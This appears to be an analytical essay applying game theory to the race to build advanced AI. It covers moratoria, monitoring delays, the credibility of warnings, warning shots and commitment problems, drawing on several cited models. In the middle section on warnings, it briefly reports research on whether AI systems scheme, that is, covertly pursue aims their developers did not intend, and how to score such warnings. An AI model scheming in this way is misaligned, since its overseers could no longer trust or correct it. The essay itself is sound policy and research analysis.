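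Finally, the countries choose only once and cannot respond to each other. In a repeated version of the model, AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and each country can see what the other did in the previous round. Suppose both countries have agreed to hold back, and each will accelerate permanently if the other breaks the agreement. Take the shared cost of 10 and ignore any profits earned before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country that cheats has a 10% chance of getting 74 and a 90% chance of getting 50. It gets 52.4 on average, less than the 60 it would get by keeping the agreement.

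Cheating becomes advantageous when the chance of AGI arriving in a round exceeds about 42%. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. The same payoffs can therefore support restraint while AGI is many rounds away but produce a dilemma when it is close.

### When each side will stop if the other does

With a shared cost of 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 54, less than the 60 it would get if both held back, so the two countries face an assurance problem. But a country that holds back alone gets only 6, so it needs to be fairly sure of its rival. If *q* is the probability it assigns to the rival's holding back, it does better to hold back when

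60*q* + 6(1 − *q*) > 54*q* + 30(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above 80%. In general, the confidence it needs is the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost, here 24/30. At a shared cost of 50 it would need only 48%. At a shared cost of 10 the ratio is 2.4, so no amount of confidence would be enough, and the assurance problem has become a prisoner's dilemma.

Unlike in the dilemma, it helps A here to prove that the race costs it too much. If A shows that it would lose a further 30 by accelerating, its rival can be certain that A will hold back. The rival then holds back too, because that gives it 60 rather than 54. Even without facing that loss, A could persuade its rival with credible evidence that it would stop if the rival stopped. Financial accounts that show heavy losses are poor evidence of this, because a developer can lose money every month and still intend to seize the whole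 market when its rival pauses.

Even if evidence about A's payoffs convinces B that A would like both of them to stop, B may still fear that A will race to protect itself because it distrusts B. A halt that B can see addresses this fear more directly than financial records do.

How likely must a catastrophe be to turn a dilemma into an assurance problem? The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses a simple model in which nothing changes if neither side builds. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm from a catastrophe and *r* the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. Building alone is worth (1 − *r*)*W* − *rD*, which is negative when

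*r* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The post is a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that an agreement could work only if the probability of doom were well above 50%. That would be true if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

As the post points out, this threshold does not depend on the harm from losing the race. But that harm does affect how much trust a deal requires. With a 20% chance of catastrophe and the same nine-to-one ratio, a side needs 44% confidence in its rival if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 71% if losing is five times as bad. Someone who dreads a Chinese or American victory may therefore agree that the race is an assurance problem and still refuse to stop.

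### When a moratorium serves each country's own interest

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models competing teams that each decide once how much safety to give up for speed. In this model, hostility between the teams makes disaster more likely, and knowing about one another's progress can too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds on that model but allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning.

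The paper's model has two states that can either race toward artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant field, or pause to make it safe. A safe victory is worth 1. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system, in which case both states suffer a loss of *C*. The model's formulas give two thresholds for *C* when the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and small differences in speed matter a great deal. Above about 1.6, each state will pause if the other does. Above about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races.

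In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states race below 1.6, face an assurance problem between 1.6 and 8.9, and can hold to a moratorium without trust above 8.9. The danger there depends on the winner's choice, so a state that pauses alone and still wins has prevented the catastrophe. RAND's model has no such upper threshold, because one country's acceleration endangers both countries whichever wins.

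A less predictable race makes a moratorium easier. In the case above, a state that races while an equal rival pauses wins about 82% of the time. If greater technological uncertainty cuts this to 68%, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. Lowering the stakes has a similar effect, because a state has less reason to rush if it would still share in the benefits after losing.

In an unequal race, only the laggard may need persuading. Suppose one state has a lead slightly larger than its rival could close by racing while the leader paused. By the same formulas, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does once *C* is above about 1.4, but the laggard also pauses only when *C* is above 3.6. Between those values, the laggard uses the leader's pause to try to overtake. The leader therefore gains nothing by proving that it fears the race, because the laggard's decision to pause depends on how much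 the laggard fears it.

These thresholds are probably too low, because a pause in the model changes neither the states' odds of winning nor the size of the prize. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the preprint, they write that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect the benefits of racing to exceed the costs. They claim only to have refuted the view that a moratorium is always against a state's interest.

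### When the danger grows with the technology

A race can also turn into a different game as it goes on. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good. The hazard, the rate at which a disaster threatens to end their profits, depends on the leader's progress. It disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

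A firm deciding whether to continue compares two rates. Further progress raises its future profits by some percentage a month, which is the derivative of the logarithm of profit with respect to its own technology. Further progress also exposes all of those profits to the hazard. If its rival's technology stays where it is, the firm should stop as soon as the hazard is at least as high as the growth in profit:

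∂ log *π*/∂*t* ≤ *λ*(*t*),

where *π* is profit, *t* is the firm's own technology measured in months of development, and *λ* is the hazard.

Suppose that progress raises profit by 3% a month, while the hazard starts at 1% a month and rises by 0.1 percentage points each month. The firm should stop when 1 + 0.1*t* = 3, which is at month 20. At month 10, the hazard is only 2%, so the firm continues even if its rival has stopped. From month 20 on, it prefers to stop if its rival does. Even if both firms stop at month 20, the accumulated hazard is already 0.4, so the probability that a disaster has happened by then is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about 33%.

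The model includes no spending on development, so a firm can't show that it is near its threshold by revealing how much it spends. Low profits may even suggest that it is further from its threshold. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms in a larger market stop earlier, because they already earn wide margins and further progress adds proportionally less. A developer that reveals how little it earns may be showing its rivals that it has little to lose in a disaster.

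If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond month 20 in any equilibrium. A firm that stops at month 20 knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too, because the rival couldn't gain by continuing alone. Both can therefore stop without a treaty or a prior show of good faith.

The leader also goes at least as far as a firm would if its rival had never started. If that firm's profit growth slowed to 2% by month 10, when the hazard is also 2%, it would stop then, with a 14% chance that disaster had already happened. Here, rivalry could add up to ten months of development and 19 percentage points of risk. The two firms stop either together at the upper limit or at different times below it.

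### Why faster monitoring can first hurt

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's halt only after a random delay. Until then it keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped falls behind and remains exposed to disaster. If the average delay is long enough, an equilibrium exists in which both firms race until disaster strikes.

With faster detection, both firms eventually quit, but each would rather quit second. This creates a war of attrition in which the prize is the lead a firm builds before it learns that its rival has quit. Each firm's quitting rate is again the cost of continuing divided by the prize. Faster detection shrinks the prize, so the firms quit sooner. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the quitting rate roughly equals the detection rate when detection is fast, so if a rival would take a week on average to notice that a firm had quit, the firm holds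 out for about a week on average.

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy" type that will never stop. This differs from an opportunist, which would stop if continuing no longer paid. They find three zones of trust:

- With low trust, nobody ever stops and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, rational firms may stop together on an agreed date, but an equilibrium in which nobody stops also exists.
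- With high trust, a firm would stop first if its rival seemed too likely to hold out. This limits the chance that two rational firms race forever. At twice the odds of rationality needed to enter the zone, it is at most 25%.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the zones with a hazard of 1 per period, which means that a race that never stopped would end in disaster after one period on average. Progress raises a firm's own profit by 50% a period and cuts its rival's by 25%, and the firms discount future profit at 10%. If they take 3.3 periods on average to detect a halt, the low zone is any probability below 7% that the rival is rational, and the high zone begins at 26%. These thresholds are low because continuing to race is very likely to end in disaster, while a safe joint halt is worth ten periods of current profit. If the hazard were lower, firms would need more confidence that the rival is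 rational.

The table shows how faster detection changes the value of each course of action when that chance stays at 8%. Values are in periods of current profit and are calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

| Average time to detect a halt | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof, then stop | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 periods | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 period | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
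| 0.33 periods | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

The first two values assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date. When detection is slow, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped runs a high risk of disaster before the proof arrives, so it does better to stop as agreed. When detection takes one period, each firm does better to wait for the other, so neither stops. A firm could break the deadlock by stopping first, but racing is still better. When detection takes 0.33 periods, a rational rival would respond so quickly that stopping first becomes worthwhile.

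Moderately better monitoring can therefore prevent an agreement that worse monitoring would have allowed. The danger is greatest when a deal relies on both sides stopping at the same moment and neither would go first. If negotiators improve inspections only partway, each side may start insisting on seeing the other stop before it stops itself.

### Slowing down and speeding up again

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never resume, but a real developer can restart a training run. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction of the maximum speed. A disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research, so a pause doesn't end the danger until safety research catches up. The firms can avoid the danger completely by "pacing",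 which means advancing together at the speed of safety research.

Suppose that safety research moves at half the maximum speed, and that a month of development at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 3% and cuts its rival's by 1%. Suppose also that the hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. The main result then gives two cutoffs for the hazard, 1% and 1.5% a month. Below 1%, the firms race and cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 1.5%, pacing is still an equilibrium, but unconditional racing is not. If safety research moved at 80% of the maximum speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4% and 0.6%, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

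Below the lower cutoff, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and no signal could produce a deal that both would want. Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing together, but a firm that slows down alone may earn less. In one example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it never slows. Slowing increases the leader's profit only if the rival responds by slowing too.

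The ability to restart can support a deal as well as undermine it. Between the cutoffs, each firm can pace for as long as the other does and race forever if the other breaks away. The threat to race forever works less well if firms can hide their best models. If rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lasting lead before anyone responds.

How long cheating can go undetected without undermining a deal depends heavily on the danger. With the figures above and a discount rate of 3% a month, pacing holds with a detection delay of up to about 24 months if the hazard is 1.2% a month, but only about 11 months if the hazard is 1.1%. With a longer delay, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would gain by cheating even though both prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could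 shorten the delay, though such monitoring has its own drawbacks.

### How to tell which game the rivals are playing

A developer's reaction to a competitor's troubles is one clue. If it responds to a rival's heavy losses by raising more money, cutting prices and preparing to take over the rival's customers, it probably expects to win by waiting. If the rival falls behind for some other reason, such as a chip shortage, a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would press on, whereas one in an assurance problem would use the relief to slow down, at least if it expected the rival to stay behind for a while.

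The terms that developers seek in negotiations are better evidence. In an assurance problem, a developer would accept a deal without penalties if it could reliably see that the others had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would demand penalties even if it could see every data center perfectly, because each developer would still gain by cheating. An offer to stop on a fixed date if the others do is hard to interpret until the date arrives, because a developer that intends to wait for proof that the others have stopped could make the same offer.

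An observer could also compare how long it takes to notice a restart with how long it takes to turn a secret lead into a decisive one. If noticing takes longer, the race works like a single decision and restraint is hard to sustain. Comparing profit growth with the hazard would be just as useful, but nobody can measure the hazard, and developers act on what they believe it to be.

Rivals may want different things from AI. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models, while China may care more about spreading AI through its economy. A country that mainly wants to use the technology may gain little by coming first, and so give up little by accepting restraint at the frontier. If this is true of China, American officials who assumed it was racing for supremacy would overestimate how hard it would be to persuade.

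Two rivals who want the same thing may still disagree about how large the shared cost of racing is, and therefore about which game they are in. Suppose that in RAND's example country A believes this cost is 30 and country B believes it is 10. A would stop if B did, but B would race whatever A did. Once A understood this, it would race too, so the less worried country determines the outcome. Even if A proved beyond doubt that it fears the race and would honor a deal, B would still accelerate unless A also convinced it that the danger was greater than B had thought.

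## Will rivals believe a competitor who warns of danger?

A developer that wants its rivals to stop can tell them that the race costs it too much or that the race endangers everyone. The first message is about the developer's own affairs, while the second, if true, gives the rivals their own reason to stop. But the developer also gains time and customers when its rivals slow down, whether or not the danger is real, so they have grounds to suspect that it is exaggerating.

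AI companies have given their critics reason for this suspicion. As Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) points out, they have spent years warning that their technology could become extremely dangerous while building an enormous business on it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and raised unresolved safety questions about AI that helps build its successors. Two days later it revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A competitor could take the two announcements as a warning, an advertisement or both. Even a well-founded warning about AI would not answer the argument that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same day. He said "We can't pause" because China would not, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

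### Why a believed warning can still fail

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, models two labs that each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other. One result is a "hysteresis trap" (hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as present conditions). In this trap, labs that fear losing their position in the race set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action.

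A simple example, separate from the paper's model, shows how such a trap can arise. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of two labs 100, and each lab's work creates half the danger. A safety project costs a lab 10 and removes its half. If only one lab does the project, it also loses 20 in business, with 5 going to its rival and 15 to other companies. Let *r* be the probability of a catastrophe if neither lab does the project.

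| | Expected payoff to a lab |
|---|---|
| Neither lab does the project | −100*r* |
| Both do it | −10 |
| It does the project alone | −30 − 50*r* |
| Only its rival does the project | 5 − 50*r* |

Both labs prefer a joint project to none once *r* is above 10%. But a lab will start alone only if *r* is above 60%. If its rival is already doing the project, a lab will join in, or carry on, when *r* is above 30%. At a risk of 50%, two labs already doing the project would therefore continue, while two racing labs would keep racing, even if all four agreed about the danger.

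### How far to discount a warning

In this example, lab A gains 5 + 50*r* if lab B starts the project alone. This gain is positive at any level of danger, so A has a motive to claim that *r* is above 60% whatever its evidence shows.

Suppose the danger is either high, with a 70% chance of catastrophe, or low, with a 5% chance. B has no evidence of its own and thinks there is a 20% probability that the danger is high. A's warning system always raises an alarm when the danger is high, and it raises a false alarm one time in ten when the danger is low. An honest lab reports only real alarms, while an exaggerator warns in any case. If B thinks A is an exaggerator with probability *e*, then by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, its belief after a warning should be

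P(high | warning) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × [*e* + 0.1(1 − *e*)]).

| Probability that A is an exaggerator | B's belief that the danger is high | B's estimate of the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 51% |
| 25% | 43% | 33% |
| 50% | 31% | 25% |
| 100% | 20% | 18% |

If there is an even chance that A is exaggerating, its warning should raise B's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 18% to 25%. If B were sure that A was honest, the estimate would rise to 51%, so the doubt removes more than three quarters of the warning's effect. But even 51% is below the 60% B would need to start the project alone.

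### Acting first, opening the evidence, asking an outsider

A can do better by starting the project itself. If A has seen no alarm, it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, so a project that costs 10 isn't worthwhile even if B joins. If A has seen an alarm, it puts the chance at 51%, and a joint project would save it about 41. So as long as B can see whether A carries the project out, only a lab that has seen an alarm would start. B should then raise its own estimate to 51%, which is high enough for B to join now that A has started.

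Acting first shows that A is sincere, but A may still be wrong. Even after A has acted, there is a 29% chance that the alarm was false. B can reduce this uncertainty only by looking at the evidence, so it matters how A chose which evidence to show.

Suppose A has ten independent tests for a model, each of which gives an alarming result half of the time if the danger is high and one time in ten if it is low. B initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is high. If A runs only one test and it gives an alarming result, B's belief should rise to 56%. If A runs all ten and shows B only an alarming one, B's belief should rise to just 28%, because ten tests will usually produce at least one alarm even when the danger is low. Publishing all ten results would be far more informative. Five alarms out of ten would raise B's belief to 98%, and one alarm out of ten would lower it to less than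 1%.

The early-warning paper's second result is that selectively disclosing evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in the evidence that labs share. A warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence for themselves. This is a problem for the lab that is furthest ahead, which may be the first to see a new danger, because its rivals may not yet have a model to repeat the test on. It could let them test its own model, but that would show them what it has built.

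Rivals may also repeat a test and still disagree about what it shows. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) examines the evidence that AI systems "scheme", or covertly pursue aims that their developers did not intend. It concludes that many of the research practices behind this evidence aren't rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. The title refers to earlier attempts to teach language to apes, which caused great excitement but failed because of researcher bias, weak scientific practice and a lack of agreement on what would count as success. A competitor who wants to dismiss a warning about scheming can therefore find respectable reasons to do so. The early-warning paper offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming (a structured argument that a system is safe). It also assesses whether existing warning systems are strategy-proof,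 meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting.

An outside evaluator with no stake in the race would have no commercial reason to exaggerate. But an evaluator that depends on the lab for fees or access has a stake, and an organization founded to warn about AI has a different kind of stake. People can also mislead themselves without a commercial motive, as the ape researchers did. Rivals would have more reason to trust an evaluator that they had chosen jointly and that had to publish reassuring results as well as alarming ones.

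### What a warning gives away about capabilities

A lab that warns about a dangerous model also tells its rivals that the model exists. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled how knowledge of capabilities affects risk-taking. Two states race to develop a military technology. State *i* has a fixed capability *x*_i and chooses a safety level *s*_i between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins. Safety costs performance, so the state's performance is *k*_i = *x*_i − *s*_i, and it wins with probability

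*e*^(*mk*_i) / (*e*^(*mk*_i) + *e*^(*mk*_j)).

The parameter *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 65% chance of winning. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *η* to the loser, where *η* is the enmity between them, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

When the states can see each other's capabilities, their safety levels depend on the gap in capability between them. In the extreme case where any lead is decisive, the leader wins, and its safety level is the gap divided by the enmity, *η*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, the leader can be completely safe if the gap is 0.9, but the risk of disaster is 50% at a gap of 0.45 and 90% at a gap of 0.09. When each state knows only its own capability, strong states can be cautious, while weak ones take fewer precautions.

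Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities lowers risk when leads are not very decisive and raises it when they are. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9, the change comes at *m* = 6. A state that doesn't know even its own capability takes no more risk on average than one that does, because it can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When states lack this knowledge, risk also rises if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, as they might with AI. If both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, each side chooses little more than half the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered.

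A warning that reveals a large lead may calm the race, while one that shows the competitors are nearly level may make it more reckless. These effects come from what the warning discloses about capabilities. The states in the model already know how dangerous the technology is, so the model doesn't cover warnings that change their minds about the danger.

Exaggerating capability can also backfire. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, but the United States responded by building faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

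A laboratory experiment also suggests that competitors who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race, the opponent's behavior and momentum from the first round. These findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers did not preregister. The experiment varied only players' risk to themselves, so it can't show how people respond to a shared danger.

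Sharing research may have a different effect from revealing who is ahead. In the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), labs that fully share their capability findings slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Real releases fall short of this because labs publish late and keep some work private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

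### Would a smaller disaster persuade them?

If rivals discount warnings, an actual accident might convince them. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that it would not. He starts from real options theory, which treats an investment as a right that its holder can use now or later. Great uncertainty normally makes it worthwhile to wait. Tan asks why the United States and China are nevertheless speeding up. In his model, the first side to deploy AGI gets

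(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the other side gets

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

Here *V* is the value of AGI, *S* the loser's share of it, *π* the probability that the system is safe, *D* the harm to each side from a catastrophe, and *I* the leader's investment. The catastrophe term is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a side compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however large *D* is.

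Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 500, *π* is 0.8 and the loser gets nothing. Each side would rather lead than follow once *V* exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. Now suppose a "warning shot", a disaster well short of extinction, convinces both sides that *D* is 1,000. The threshold for deployment to have a positive expected value rises to 262.5, but each side would still rather lead than follow once *V* exceeds 12.5, so the race continues.

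A warning shot could speed up the race to deploy by making a catastrophe seem more harmful. Suppose one side thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 79% chance. If *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, is 500, that side's threshold for deploying first is 6.25. If *D* is 1,000, the threshold falls to zero. The side most afraid of a catastrophe then has the strongest reason to deploy before a less careful rival.

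The cancellation depends on Tan comparing leading only with following, which assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, however, can see a rival stop and then stop too. Suppose that *V* is 100, inside the suicide region, and that both sides can wait, which is worth 0 to each. With *D* at 500, leading is worth −30 and following −100. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first, which is worth −65. This is an assurance problem, and a side should wait if it is at least 54% confident that its rival will. With *D* at 1,000, it needs only 21% confidence, so the warning shot makes restraint much easier in this version of the game.

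A disaster would probably also change what the two sides believe about *π*, which does not cancel. If their estimate of the chance that deployment is safe fell from 80% to 10%, the threshold for leading would rise from 12.5 to 100. News that a catastrophe is more likely should therefore slow Tan's race more than news that it would be worse.

The assumption that the winner takes everything is also disputable. If the loser kept 40% of the value, the threshold in the example would be 62.5, and at 50% neither side would gain by leading. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the United States and China are in a race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rivalry between states, a laggard will not use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan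 Trap*, argue that even if AGI would be decisive, the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it likely to end in a great-power war, loss of control over AI or damage to liberal democracy.

Tan accepts that a warning shot would work if it led governments to change the payoffs, by making the side that deploys liable for harm or by requiring the winner to share the prize. The amount of liability needed is unclear. His formula gives zero for a race in which the loser gets nothing, but setting his two thresholds equal gives *D*. Another version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives 2*D*.

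Competitors also have an interest in how a disaster is interpreted. OpenAI paused some of its training after incidents in 2026, but *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a scenario in which labs respond to an AI-assisted biological attack by demanding freedom to build better defenses against pandemics. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post, adds that a severe pandemic could leave society too burdened to govern AI while barely slowing its development. Rivals would find it harder to explain away an accident if they had agreed beforehand which incidents or test results would require them all to stop.

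## Can a developer or state bind itself not to race again?

Rivals who believe each other's warnings and want the same pause may still reject it because of what one of them could do later. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war even when neither side is hiding anything. The side that expects to become weaker can't rely on its rival's promise to be generous, even a sincere one, because nothing will hold the rival to it once the rival is stronger.

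### When one side is about to pull ahead

Suppose two states are dividing benefits worth 1 today and 4 later. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on and each side pays 0.2. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning today but only a 10% chance later. By fighting today it can expect

0.5 × (1 + 4) − 0.2 = 2.3.

If the declining state waits, it can get at most 1 today. A later fight would be worth 0.1 × 4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and a rising state that could dictate terms would offer it no more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2, so the declining state fights now.

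Powell's method allows the rising state to offer more. That state could get 0.9 × 4 − 0.2 = 3.4 by fighting later, so it can credibly promise to give up at most 0.6 of the later benefits. Waiting is then worth up to 1.6 to the other state, still less than 2.3. The two states fight even though they lose a combined 0.4 by doing so and both know every number in the example.

Let *M*_R and *M*_D be what the rising and declining states can each secure by fighting now, *M*′_R what the rising state can secure by fighting later, and *B* the total benefits. Leaving aside the discounting of later benefits, Powell's condition for conflict is

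*M*′_R − *M*_R > *B* − (*M*_R + *M*_D).

The left side is the shift in power, here 3.4 − 2.3 = 1.1. The right side is what the two states save by not fighting, here 5 − 4.6 = 0.4.

The same decline would be much less dangerous if it happened slowly. Suppose the benefits arrive in five equal periods and the declining state's chance of winning falls by ten percentage points each period, from 50% to 10%. The rising state could take 10% of the benefits in the first period, 30% in the second, 50% in the third and 70% in each of the last two. Neither state would gain by fighting in any period, because the division changes along with the balance of power.

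In an AI race, fighting corresponds to racing at full speed while the odds are still even. A developer that expects its rival to come out of a pause far ahead has reason to refuse the pause, no matter how much it trusts the rival's present intentions. The terms of the pause can cause this shift in power. If both sides stop training but only one keeps building data centers, that side will be stronger when training resumes. Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over territory that affects future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in the 1967 war.

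He also argues that indivisible stakes, Fearon's third explanation for war, are really a commitment problem, because two states could draw lots for them if each could trust the other to accept the result.

Better information does not solve this problem and can even make conflict start sooner. Powell notes that for much of the 1930s, Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims and made concessions. It became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that it faced an adversary whose demands it would not meet. Similarly, a signal that exposes an opportunist may keep its rival from accepting a bad deal without leading to a good one.

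*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) asks why a rising state doesn't reduce its own future power to reassure its declining rival. States do sometimes accept demilitarized zones or abandon arms programs. In the example, a rising state that limited its later chance of winning to 72.5% would make waiting worth 2.3 to its rival, just enough to prevent the fight. The rising state would end up with 2.7, compared with 2.3 from fighting today. It gains by weakening itself, provided it can't undo the limit once the danger of a fight has passed.

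### Signals sent before an advantage arrives

Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make such a promise about AI. Under the promise they consider, it could keep developing AI and even gain a decisive strategic advantage, but it could not use that advantage to threaten another country's survival, which they call trampling. A promise not to restart a race raises much the same difficulty, except that the gain from breaking it would come from restarting rather than from trampling.

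They identify two reasons why a signal sent today may not reassure others about a country's future behavior. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large now may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that the country's aims may change, either because new leaders take office or the current ones become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. The usual signaling models assume that a party's type stays fixed.

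Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signaling model into four games, one for each of Quek's kinds of cost. State A, which may be restrained or aggressive, sends a signal of size *m*. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive conflict that would cost each side *c*. If B doesn't, A gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth *V*_D to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and B loses *V*_B, which is larger than *c*. If A doesn't exploit the advantage, both sides get 0 before any signaling costs.

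Suppose *c* is 20 and *V*_D is 100. The table shows A's payoffs.

| | Restrained state holds back | Aggressive state exploits | Aggressive state holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk or installment cost of 15 | −15 | 85 | −15 |
| Sunk or installment cost of 110 | −110 | −10 | −110 |
| Tied hands or reducible cost of 15 | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| Tied hands or reducible cost of 110 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

If A sends no signal and B attacks, A gets −20. A restrained state would therefore accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the conflict, while an aggressive state would accept up to 120, because it also expects to gain 100 from its advantage. Both would accept a cost of 15, but only the aggressive state would accept 110, so no sunk cost can show that A is restrained. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A incurs them whatever it does with its advantage.

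Tied hands and reducible costs work differently because A avoids the cost (tied hands) or recovers it (reducible costs) by holding back. If the cost is at least *V*_D, even an aggressive state does better by not using its advantage. The result is a pooling equilibrium, like the one a large enough bond produces.

The signal can't separate the types in the basic game, because an aggressive state could always send it and then hold back, which gives it 0 instead of −20. Patell and Guest therefore assume that an aggressive state also fears leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because a rival might catch up, and values that outcome at −*r*. A tied-hands signal can then separate the types if *m* is at least *V*_D + *c* and *r* is at least *c*. In the example, the penalty *m* must be at least 120 and *r* at least 20. But the aggressive state reveals itself by choosing immediate conflict, so the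 pooling outcome is better for anyone trying to prevent a war.

The penalty must also grow with the prize. If AI raised the value of dominance from 100 to 1,000, a penalty of 110 would no longer restrain an aggressive state. Damage to a state's reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty. Patell and Guest point out that American voters might not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they might be unable to punish a state with a decisive advantage.

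To model a change of type, Patell and Guest let a restrained state become aggressive with probability *p* before its advantage arrives. If an aggressive state would exploit the advantage, B expects to lose *pV*_B by holding off and *c* by attacking. It therefore tolerates the risk only when

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*_B.

If *V*_B is 200, the limit is 10%. If an aggressive leadership has a 2% chance of taking over each year, the cumulative chance would exceed that limit in the sixth year. Patell and Guest apply the limit to tied hands, but under their payoffs a penalty of at least *V*_D would restrain the new leaders too. The limit matters when B relied on A's good character, or when the new leaders value dominance more than the penalty.

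These games assume that A is certain to gain a decisive advantage. Real adversaries may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use it against them. Suppose B puts these probabilities at 50%, 50% and 30%, each assuming the previous condition holds. The risk is then 7.5%, below the 10% limit, and B would hold off without any signal. If B were certain of the first two, the risk would be 30%, and A would have to reduce it by two thirds. B may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise only has to hold until B catches up. For these reasons, Patell and Guest think several imperfect measures together might be enough.

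### Escrow

Escrow works like a bond, except that the third party can hold any valuable asset, not just money. In theory, negotiators can make this reducible cost as large as they like.

Patell and Guest see three difficulties. The first is when to return the asset. If the third party returns it on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait until then and break its promise. An asset that its owner can keep using, such as AI chips that the owner houses abroad and uses remotely, would avoid this problem because it could stay in escrow indefinitely. Alternatively, the third party could return the asset some years after AI reaches an agreed level of capability, which would give rivals a limited period of safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

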